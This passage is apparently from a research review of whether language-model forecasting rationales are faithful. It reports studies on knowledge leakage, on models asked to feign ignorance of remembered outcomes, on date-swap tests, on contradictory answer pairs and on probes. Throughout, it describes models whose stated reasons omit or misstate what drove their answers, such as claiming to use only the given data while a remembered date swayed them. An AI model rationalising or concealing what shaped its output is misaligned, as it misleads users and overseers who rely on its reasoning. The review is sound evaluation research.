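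Nemkova suggests that the models cannot judge what a given number of events means in a particular country. That may be right, but the comparison with the regression does not establish it, because the regression had much richer data. It was fitted to 968 earlier cases with known outcomes, and its features included deaths in the weeks just before the forecast. The language models were given no worked examples and only three monthly counts of events, not deaths, from an earlier period. The regression shows that recent violence carries some information about escalation, but not how well a language model would use the same information.

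Nemkova did not analyse rationales either. The study is evidence that models make default forecasts, the first step in the mechanism behind rationalisation, but not that they invent reasons for them. A rationale such as "this country has a long-running conflict" could have been faithful, but one that cited a recent rise in attacks would have been a rationalisation, because the prompt contained no information about recent attacks.

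### Knowledge that the model should not use

The opposite problem arises when a model has seen the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Researchers often test forecasting methods on past events because waiting for new ones takes months or years, but a language model may have read about those past events in training. Knowledge leakage is the use of remembered outcomes in a forecast that should not draw on them.

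*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) models leakage in forecasts about companies as the product of two quantities: L, how much the model has memorised about a company in the period to be forecast, and γ, how strongly memorised content generally influences the model's forecasts. If γ is zero, nothing leaks, however much the model has memorised. A rationale can therefore omit something the model has memorised without omitting anything that influenced the forecast.

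A popular remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They instructed the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end), and the other 276 questions were settled after the latest cutoff. The models did not know the later outcomes, but they had to simulate ignorance of the earlier ones, which they had probably seen in training.

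The models answered with a probability p. Li and colleagues scored it with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 earns 0.25. Their measure of leakage is

gap = average score on unseen outcomes − average score on seen outcomes.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap that existed without it. If it had worked and the two sets of questions had been equally hard, the remaining gap would have been about zero. The share closed ranged from 91% for business questions to 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that models memorise heavily reported events more deeply, which makes those memories harder to suppress.

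### Were the later questions simply harder?

A gap could also arise because the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this using Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that figure appears to be for the models without the instruction. With the instruction, the average gap was between 0.064 and 0.097, depending on the type of model and prompt, which is still roughly six to nine times the difference for the users.

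The human comparison has a weakness, though. A model that truly forecast as if it were January 2023 would have had to predict at most 15 months ahead for the earlier questions and at least two years ahead for the later ones, which alone could have made the later ones harder. Metaculus users didn't have this problem because they made their forecasts soon after each question opened. Their scores were also close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5, so they might not have revealed a moderate difference in difficulty.

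Comparing two models avoids these problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data extended to about the end of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. DeepSeek could therefore have seen the outcomes of questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1 could not. On these questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On outcomes that neither model had seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21, so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's errors also jumped at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date. This check involves only two models, but its results are easier to explain by leakage than by differences in question difficulty.

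### Do clean reasoning traces hide rationalisations?

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check whether the models' reasoning traces were logically consistent and whether they mentioned anything that became known only after the permitted date. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 94% of 36 sampled traces. The three reasoning models, which developers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, mentioned no later information in 98.8% of their traces, compared with 98.2% for the other six models. Yet the gap in scores was larger for the reasoning models, at 0.097 against 0.067 for the others.

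Li and colleagues conclude that the models rationalise outcomes they remember. They suggest that reinforcement learning rewards both compliant traces and correct answers, and so teaches a model to write arguments that look compliant but lead to the answer it has stored. This explanation is speculative, because they did not compare the same model before and after such training. The reasoning models may instead have memorised more. The advantage in clean traces was only 0.6 percentage points.

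Leakage lets a model do better just because the outcome was in its training data. This should not happen if every trace gave a complete account of its forecast, so some traces must omit an influence. The averages cannot show which traces do this, or whether the arguments in them affected the forecasts.

The difficulty appears in one of the paper's examples, a question about whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. A Gemini model argued that ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested a rough starting point of 10–20%, and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. Memory of the outcome might explain the drop from 10–20% to 4%, but a careful forecaster without that memory could also start from the base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) and lower it because neither side seemed ready to stop fighting.

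The model may have remembered the outcome and based the 4% directly on that memory, in which case the argument about past conflicts was a rationalisation. Or the memory may have led the model to pick that argument over others, much as Wan and colleagues found that early leanings influenced the content of traces. The argument may then have produced the low number, in which case the rationale contributed to the forecast but gave an incomplete account of it. Memory may also have played no part in this answer.

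An experimenter could separate some of these cases by giving the trace to a model whose training ended before the event. If the second model also forecast about 4%, the written argument would be enough to support the forecast. If it stayed at 10–20%, the first model would probably have used something that was not in the trace. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

The clearest case of leakage among their examples came from a different Gemini model. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application. The instruction ruled out this information, but if the model relied on it, the explanation was faithful and not a rationalisation. Whether a trace follows the rules of a test therefore does not show whether it is faithful.

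### What models remember of economic series

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could recall the numbers in a series. They asked it for the closing value of the S&P 500 share index on particular days and gave it no other information. Its average error was 0.61% for days before its training cutoff in October 2023 and 16.87% for days after it.

In a variation of this test, the prompt also supplied the previous two closing values, and the average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index usually moves little in a day, so repeating the last value is nearly as accurate as remembering the right one. A small error on such a series is therefore weak evidence of either memory or skill. The direction of the forecasts was more revealing, since GPT-4o correctly indicated whether the index rose or fell on 81% of days before the cutoff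 but only 54% after it.

Recall was also better for more prominent companies. For share prices from 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3.16% among the largest fifth of companies and 15.24% among the smallest fifth. The sales of a single shop, as in the earlier example, would usually not be in the training data.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that forecasts of already-seen outcomes cannot show how well a model forecasts. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from a lack of skill or from a model that remembers the outcome but imitates a forecaster who does not. They illustrated the problem with US economic growth, telling GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, the model's answers for 2011 to 2023 fell on the correct side of a 2.5% threshold 98% of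 the time. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right on about 69% of the rest. This lower accuracy might mean that the model successfully forgot the outcomes or that it convincingly imitated forgetting them.

Their proof concerns what a model's outputs can establish without further assumptions. It means that a poor forecast with a modest rationale does not prove that the model lacked the answer. Other comparisons, such as the one between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, can still show that leakage occurs on average.

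A model's memory can also be partial. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the publication dates of 13 economic series. For each day in a 60-week period, they asked the model to imagine it was that day and name the latest month for which data were available. On 20.2% of days, the model wrongly treated at least one unpublished figure as available in most of its answers. These mistakes tended to occur in the few days before publication, which suggests a vague memory for dates more than an attempt to conceal knowledge.

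Crane and colleagues also asked the model for values in quarters after its training cutoff. The model continued each series along a fairly smooth trend and missed the sharp movements that followed. The prompt had forbidden ranges and told the model to make an estimate if unsure, so the numbers looked precise partly because of the instructions. A rationale that presented such a number as a detailed reading of current conditions would be misleading, even though a smooth trend can be a sensible default.

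### The same data under two dates

The evidence closest to rationalisation in numerical forecasting comes from *Fake Date Tests*. The economists Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev asked models to forecast US interest rates, inflation and growth one year ahead. Each prompt supplied the latest values of all three. One version gave the true date of those values, and the other gave the date as February 2030. Both instructed the model not to use its own knowledge of anything after a cutoff three years before the true date. A model that followed this instruction should have given similar forecasts in both versions, because the economic figures were identical.

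Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1.0%, economic growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. In a sample response under the true date, DeepSeek-V3.1 argued that weak growth was a more urgent problem than inflation and correctly forecast that the central bank would cut the rate to 0.0%. In a sample response under the 2030 date, it argued that controlling inflation had to take priority and forecast a rise to 2.5%. Both explanations began with the words "Based solely on the data provided".

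That opening cannot be accurate for both versions. Two single responses might differ by chance, but the full sets of forecasts also differed, so the date must have influenced them. Neither explanation mentions the date. Each economic argument is plausible on its own, and a reader who saw only the first would have little reason to suspect that anything besides the three figures had affected the forecast.

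The test does not show exactly what the model used. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the banking crisis but not what interest rates would be a year later. The instruction ruled out both kinds of knowledge, but only knowing the later interest rates would be foresight. Eliseev and Seleznev ran another test in which the models could use everything up to the forecast date. The forecasts still differed between the true and false dates, though this version cannot separate knowledge of the background from that of the outcome.

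The models might also respond to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035, which the models could not remember. Those forecasts also varied somewhat, but usually much less than the forecasts under true and false dates, so memory of the period more likely explains most of the large differences.

As with the NATO question, some leakage was visible in the explanation. When forecasting inflation from August 2008, Qwen3 Instruct cited a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, a mistake that readers can catch from the dates. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanation for November 2008 contains no such mistake, and its omission can be detected only with the second version of the prompt.

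The argument about weak growth may still have helped to produce the 0.0% forecast. Memory of the crisis could have led the model to emphasise weak growth, which could then have lowered its forecast. The explanation would then be wrong about its sources but right about one step in the reasoning. If the model instead recalled the rate itself, the whole argument would be a rationalisation.

### A guess and a memory with the same explanation

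In the shop example, a model that picked 110 because it was a convenient round number could cite crossing averages as its reason. If the shop were well known, a model could also cite them after remembering the month nine sales figure from a news report in its training data. The explanation would be a rationalisation in both cases, but it would hide a lack of knowledge in the first and knowledge of the actual figure in the second.

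More knowledge would therefore not necessarily make the explanation more faithful. The model might accurately recall the answer instead of guessing badly, and still write the same paragraph about moving averages. Developers can try to suppress the memory inside the model, as *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) does by amplifying the model's awareness of time, but a model that can no longer recall the answer may go back to guessing.

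Changing the shop's name and the dates while keeping the eight sales figures would help to test whether the forecast came from memory. If it did, it should change. It should stay the same if it came from a preference for round numbers or if it really followed from the moving averages, so ruling out memory would not confirm the stated reason.

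## Experiments that change the data, the prompt or the reasoning

If a rationale names the real cause of a forecast, changing that cause should change the forecast. Researchers have tested this by changing the data a model receives, the wording of its prompt or the reasoning it writes. Forecasts of numerical series usually change when the data change, and in two specially trained systems they also change when the reasoning does. The clearest examples of models changing their reasons to fit an answer come from factual questions rather than forecasts.

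In the shop example, the model forecast 110, and its stated reason was that the three-month average had just crossed above the six-month average. Suppose an experimenter raises month three from 105 to 111 and leaves the other figures alone. The six-month average at month eight rises from 105.00 to 106.00, while the three-month average stays at 105.67. The shorter average has now just crossed below the longer one, so a forecast based on the crossing should fall. If the forecast stays at 110 and the stated reason becomes the steadily rising lows, the original forecast probably did not depend on the crossing. If the forecast falls, the crossing may have mattered, but the change to month three could also have lowered the forecast in some other way.

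Changing the data and changing the reasoning test different things. In the notation used here, x is the series, r is the rationale and y is the forecast. An experiment that changes the data compares p(y | x) with p(y | x′), which shows whether a factor named in the rationale affects the forecast. An experiment that changes the reasoning compares p(y | x, r) with p(y | x, r′), which shows whether the written text affects the forecast. The results can differ, because "Sales have been rising" may correctly name the cause of a forecast even if writing the sentence had no effect on the number.

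### Changing the data

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, examined how GPT-4o uses a series. They took 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a platform where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. GPT-4o received 12 weeks of returns for the ten stocks, without their names, and produced its own ranking. The researchers then estimated how much each past week contributed:

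rank = γ + β₁ × (latest week's return) + β₂ × (return the week before) + … + error.

The coefficient for the latest week was more than ten times as large as that for the week before. When the researchers replaced the returns with each stock's rank in past weeks, those ranks explained 84% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings, and the latest week's rank accounted for most of this. GPT-4o was largely repeating last week's order, so its forecasts clearly depended on the data. This was a poor strategy, because stocks that had just done well tended to do worse the following week.

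A simulation showed how rigid this dependence was. Chen and colleagues generated monthly market returns with different autocorrelations, written ρ, which measure how strongly each month resembles the one before. They asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. In such a series, a month that is one point above average changes the expected total return over the next six months by

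ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + ρ⁴ + ρ⁵ + ρ⁶ points.

That is about 4.2 points when ρ is 0.9, nothing when ρ is 0, and about −0.2 when ρ is −0.9. A good forecaster would therefore treat a strong latest month as good news in one kind of series and ignore it in another. GPT-4o's coefficients for the latest month barely changed, at 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 respectively. They are on a different scale, so only the pattern is comparable. Relabelling the stock returns as changes in company cash flow also made little difference. GPT-4o's forecasts depended on the figures, but it used them in much the same way whatever kind of series they formed.

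Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain 438 of its market forecasts, then used a second prompt to summarise the explanations. The main reason it gave was the recent run of positive returns, which agrees with the regressions. This is some limited evidence that the explanations were faithful on average, even though the forecasts were bad. Market commentators also usually cite recent momentum, so GPT-4o could have given that reason without access to what had determined its answer. And because the summary covers all the explanations at once, it does not show whether the explanation for a particular month matched that month's forecast.

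A more direct test is to remove the evidence that an individual rationale cites. *TRIAGE* (2026) did this with a system that predicts patients' risk from irregularly timed medical measurements. For 1,000 patients, the researchers selected sentences from the rationale, erased the measurements those sentences cited and ran the model again. The more of the cited measurements they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the originals. Erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference.

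Erasing half of the cited evidence also changed the rationales. A GPT-5.1 judge rated each original sentence from 1 (retained in the new rationale) to 5 (absent). Sentences that had lost their evidence averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. These results suggest that the rationales depend on the data, but the random comparison is lenient. A doctor who had never seen the model would also cite the most important measurements, and erasing those would change most predictions. Erasing equally important but uncited measurements would be a harder test. Researchers have used a similar approach for forecasts of events. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for example, removes evidence from the prompt and measures the change in the stated probability.

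### Changing the prompt

Prompts often include material that sounds as if it should influence a forecast. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested one example, descriptions of imaginary experts. They had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. The model forecast inflation, core inflation (excluding items such as food and energy), economic growth and unemployment as each of 2,368 personas. One persona was an economist who studies whether the business cycles of the euro area and the United States move together. For comparison, the researchers ran the same prompt 100 times per round without a persona.

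Removing the personas changed the average error of the median forecast by 0.01 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The forecasts themselves could still have changed, since forecasts of 1.8% and 2.2% are equally accurate if inflation turns out to be 2.0%.

The spread of the forecasts is stronger evidence that the personas had little influence. For inflation in the current year, the standard deviation across personas was typically 0.030 percentage points, compared with 0.164 among the human experts. For long-term unemployment, the figures were 0.024 and 0.582. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the forecasts) was typically zero for most variables and horizons, so at least half of the personas were giving the same number.

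This agreement may have arisen because GPT-4o stayed close to the median forecasts from the previous survey round, whatever persona it had. Every prompt contained those medians, along with the latest economic figures and the central bank's most recent statement. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest removing items like these from the prompt in future work to find out which ones matter. They also note that Hansen and colleagues found that accuracy did drop without personas in an earlier study of the equivalent US survey.

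These results don't show rationalisation, because the study asked for numbers only and so collected no rationales. Forecasters with the same data also arguably should give the same forecast, whatever their biographies. The results would count against a rationale only if it attributed the forecast to the persona, for instance to special expertise in business cycles.

Instructions about how to reason have larger effects. *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (Yang, 2025) compared several prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The simplest gave 15 daily values, their dates and a description of what was measured, and asked for the next value. Others added an instruction to think step by step, sometimes with a worked example. The most elaborate told the model to split the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and short-term variation,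 predict each part and combine the predictions.

| Average absolute error | Visitors to a place | City temperature | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 6.63 | 6.15 | 412 |
| Step by step | 7.23 | 6.28 | 453 |
| Step by step, with example | 7.62 | 5.37 | 383 |
| Splitting the series, with example | 10.17 | 10.20 | 1,225 |

No prompt was consistently best, and context alone often did about as well as the best alternative. But more context is not always useful. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024), adding captions improved forecasts only slightly, and in one case the model mistook the trend described in a caption for its opposite.

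Yang also read the outputs and found evidence both for and against rationalisation. The model often set out a plan, then abandoned it and based its forecast on the last few values, so the plan would mislead a reader who took it as an account of the forecast. But when the model split the series into parts, it often failed to subtract the trend before estimating the seasonal pattern, and some of its forecasts were two or three times too large. In the shop example, this would be like adding a trend of 107 to a "seasonal effect" of 105 and forecasting 212. A quick look at the sales figures would not produce 212, so such a mistake suggests that the model calculated its forecast from the steps it had written.

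### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for rationalisation without planting hints or editing the models' reasoning. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. The 4,834 pairs covered facts such as locations, film release dates and book lengths.

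In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, but its reasoning was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

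The researchers collected ten responses to every question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions of the question. The model had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question overall. The version it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

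| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The lowest rates should also be read with caution, because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. The 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only two pairs.

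With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, that model declined to answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, usually for lack of information. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. In about 80% of the unfaithful pairs under the longer limit, the model had declined at least once under the shorter one. The researchers read some of these responses and found invented reasons for a yes or a no in the longer traces. This supports the idea that rationalisation fills gaps in knowledge, at least for this model. Allowing models to answer "N/A" made most of them slightly more faithful but did not remove the problem.

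The most common pattern was a change in the stated facts. A model might give a film different release dates in the two versions of a question, so that the same answer seemed right both times. This looks like rationalisation, but Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question may affect which date the model recalls, and that the date may then determine the answer. In that case, a rationale with the wrong date would still faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

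They argue against this explanation partly because the errors were selective, with a fact right in one version and wrong in the other. But they had chosen pairs in which the model got one version wrong much more often, so wrong facts would tend to appear in that version anyway. Their better evidence is the pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the salt flat. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, these made up a median of 18% of those pairs. Even in these cases, the wording might have prompted a different argument that then led to the answer. Ruling this out requires evidence of what the model was inclined to answer before it began to reason.

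The same method would work for forecasts. An experimenter could ask whether the shop's sales in month nine will be above 107, and separately whether they will be 107 or lower. If the model usually answers yes to both, citing the rising lows for one question and the narrowing gap between the averages for the other, its reasons depend on the wording of the question. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that rationalisation is harder to detect where several arguments are defensible, as they usually are in forecasting.

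### Changing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced the tests that most later work builds on. In their truncation test, they cut off a reasoning trace after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences probably contributed nothing to it. In another test, they added mistakes to the trace and checked whether the answer changed. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the amount of post-hoc reasoning varied widely, and larger models tended to be less faithful.

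*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted both tests and found that corrupting a model's reasoning changed its answer much more often when that reasoning had split the question into smaller ones. These early experiments used questions with known answers, not forecasts.

The strongest evidence that reasoning can affect numerical forecasts comes from Time-R1, a seven-billion-parameter language model. In *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained it to write out its reasoning and then forecast the next 96 values of a series. They tested it on two sets of electricity records, ETTh1 and ETTm2, and on wind measurements. In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another sample from the same dataset. In another, they reversed the main conclusions, for example by changing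 a rising trend to a falling one, but kept the format and style. Both tests left the series unchanged. They also trained a version that forecast without reasoning.

| Mean squared error | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
| No reasoning | 6.06 (+3.2%) | 5.91 (+4.3%) | 1,447 (+6.9%) |
| Another sample's reasoning | 6.51 (+10.9%) | 6.32 (+11.5%) | 1,590 (+17.5%) |
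| Reversed conclusions | 6.70 (+14.1%) | 6.52 (+15.1%) | 1,655 (+22.3%) |

Time-R1's forecasts evidently depended on its reasoning text, because replacing that text with the wrong reasoning led to larger errors than using no reasoning at all. It is unclear whether the forecasts followed the content of the text or whether text that contradicted the series disrupted the model.

Unfamiliar style cannot explain the results with another sample's reasoning, because Time-R1 had written that text itself. However, the mismatch between the text and the series was unfamiliar, and it might have disturbed the forecast whatever the text said. Reversed conclusions harmed the forecasts more than borrowed ones did. This is expected if content matters, because a borrowed description will sometimes fit the series. But the reversed versions were also reworded, and the experiment did not include a version reworded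 without a change of meaning. The size of an error also does not show its direction. A model that follows its reasoning should forecast lower values when "rising" becomes "falling", while a confused model could miss in either direction.

The effects were also moderate. A 22% increase in mean squared error means the typical error is about 11% larger. On ETTh1, Time-R1 with reversed conclusions was still more accurate than 11 of the 14 other forecasting methods in the paper. The model probably took much of its forecast directly from the series and used the reasoning to adjust it.

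Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, did measure direction. Their system joins a language model to a time-series foundation model. The language model reads the series and a description of an event, such as a heatwave, then writes its reasoning and finishes with an instruction about when and how strongly the event will affect the series. The foundation model produces the numbers using the language model's internal representation of the series, the event and the reasoning.

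The researchers replaced the stated strength of the effect with five alternatives, from lowest to highest, and generated a new forecast for each. Stronger wording generally produced higher forecasts. The rank correlation was 0.74 (chance would give 0), and the forecasts moved in the expected direction 97% of the time (chance would give 50%). Disruption alone would not produce such an orderly response, so the content of the instruction mattered. However, the system was designed to work this way, and most chatbots have no separate forecasting component that takes instructions. The test also changed only the final instruction, so it does not show whether the preceding argument had any influence.

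Both systems learned from rationales written with hindsight. For Time-R1, another model received the true future values and wrote reasoning that led to them. For TimeOmni-o1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning and the instruction after seeing the outcome. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats such reasoning as post-hoc rationalisation and warns that it differs from what a model can write when it does not know the answer. Yet in both systems the forecasts came to depend on the reasoning text, so training on rationalisations can still produce a model whose own reasoning affects its forecasts.

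### A missing experiment

No published study appears to have shown a model giving the same forecast for a numerical series while changing its technical reasons. That would be the most direct demonstration of the behaviour in the shop example, where the model keeps answering 110 but changes its reason from crossing averages to rising lows.

The closest result is the Execution Gap that Ashok and colleagues found, in which a model correctly explains how a text should affect a forecast but fails to improve the forecast enough. The leading models forecast about as well as a specialised forecasting model when they had only the historical data, so general weakness with numbers is an unlikely reason for the gap. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the effect correctly and improved the forecast in up to 75% of tasks. No model improved a forecast after explaining the effect wrongly, which may mean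 that the explanations helped to produce the forecasts, or only that models fail at both explaining and forecasting on the hardest tasks.

Forecasts in the gap may have changed, and the explanations were about the accompanying text, not technical indicators. A closer test would alter a series so that an indicator reverses, as raising month three does in the shop example. It would record the forecast and the explanation over many runs, with a set of runs on the unaltered series for comparison.

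## Is the forecast settled before the reasoning starts?

Language models that forecast events often give the same answer with or without a reasoning trace, though this alone does not make their rationales false. The most detailed evidence comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, in which Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and colleagues studied two models that Eternis had trained for forecasting. The models have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

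The models answered questions about news events. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have their first court hearing, and the correct answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts included about five news articles. The model wrote a reasoning trace, then a short answer and the probability that it was correct. A forecast in this study is therefore usually a name and a probability, not the next value of a series.

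### Answering without a trace

Sarfati and colleagues forced the larger model to answer without writing out any reasoning. They gave it the usual prompt, then started its reply with an empty reasoning section and the marker that opens the answer. For each question, they ran the model ten times this way and ten times with its normal reasoning, then checked whether the forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer.

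| Question set | Questions | Articles in the prompt | Same answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 302 | Yes | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | Yes | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | No | 56% | 0.78 |

The model's stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and left it unchanged in 72%. The other 24% presumably ended in a different wrong answer.

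The researchers also read the probabilities of whole answers from the model's output, without sampling. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the list of candidates. Reasoning mostly made the leading candidate more probable. They conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

Some of the disagreement in the table is probably random, because two sets of reasoned answers would not always match either. The smaller model gave its most common answer in only 30% to 66% of reasoned runs, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed. The agreement rates may therefore understate how early the model settles on an answer. However, the small gain in accuracy understates the effect of reasoning, since replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. The reasoned answer differed from the forced one on a third of the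 test questions, and the trace may have helped produce the answer in those cases.

How settled the model was also varied between questions. Sarfati and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the eight most probable forced answers,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the probability of candidate i. H runs from 0 (complete certainty) to about 2.1 (an even spread). They split the test questions into thirds by this measure.

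| Forced answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one candidate | 54% | 56% |
| In between | 35% | 39% |
| Spread over several candidates | 9% | 13% |

The paper describes reasoning as useful in the middle group and almost no help in the last, but the gain is four points in both. Each group has about 100 questions, so the gain is only about four questions and the pattern is uncertain. The evidence is clearer that concentrated early answers were right much more often. The researchers also let the model skip its reasoning when signals from the forced answer suggested that it had already settled, which cut the generated text by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

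### Answers that were already in the articles

A model may settle on a forecast early because the prompt contains the answer. The smaller Eternis model was right on 86–94% of questions when an article mentioned the correct answer and on 26–33% when none did. If an article mentions the answer, the model can find it without reasoning, and a rationale that cites the article could be faithful.

This explains only some of the early answers. The articles contained the correct answer for 16% of the questions where the forced answers were most concentrated, and for 5% of those where they were most spread out. In the other cases the model must have inferred the answer from related information or relied on what it learned in training. Sarfati and colleagues take the gap in accuracy as a sign that the model retrieves answers from the prompt when it can. That is plausible, but questions whose answers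 already appear in the news may also be easier in other ways.

### Removing and planting articles

To find out whether the smaller model's traces reflected the evidence behind its forecasts, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions. This gave 1,303 pairs of original and altered prompts. They ran each prompt three times and defined the change in the forecast as the difference between the average stated probabilities. For the reasoning, they used

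change = similarity among the original traces − similarity between the original and new traces.

The similarity score combined overlap in words and in character sequences. A positive result means that removing the article changed the text more than rerunning the same prompt would have.

Changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215. The probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally varies. If removing an article changes the forecast but not the reasoning, the reasoning probably does not report that article's influence.

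But text similarity is a rough measure of reasoning. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses an argument and barely affects the overlap, and a paraphrase can lower the overlap without changing the argument. The change in stated probability is also a rough measure of whether the forecast changed. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs of the same prompt, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.08 and will exceed 0.05 more than half the time by chance. Some of the 107 cases may therefore be ones where neither the forecast nor the reasoning really changed. The measure can also miss real changes, such as when a model switches its prediction from one court to another but gives 60% confidence each time.

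Planting a misleading article gave a very different result. Claude Sonnet wrote one for each of 489 questions and also judged whether the forecasting model's traces mentioned it. On 81.2% of questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

The two tests are hard to compare. A trace cannot cite an article that is no longer in the prompt, so the removal test had to rely on similarity, whereas the planting test counted a question as openly cited if even one of three responses mentioned the article. Still, models may actually acknowledge misleading information more often. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. The model acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A genuine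 article that supports the obvious forecast is more like a helpful hint. If the pattern carries over to forecasting, experiments with planted falsehoods would make rationales look more faithful than they are in ordinary use.

### Reading the model's confidence with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Training a probe does not alter the model. Sarfati and colleagues ran the smaller Eternis model on thousands of past questions and recorded its activations, X, at one layer. They combined the activations for all the tokens into a summary, φ(X), from which the probe computed

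p = σ(w · φ(X) + b).

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the weights w and the constant b to minimise a loss of −log p when the model's final answer was correct and −log(1 − p) when it was wrong. The result is an estimate of whether the answer is right, but it does not identify the answer or the reasons for it.

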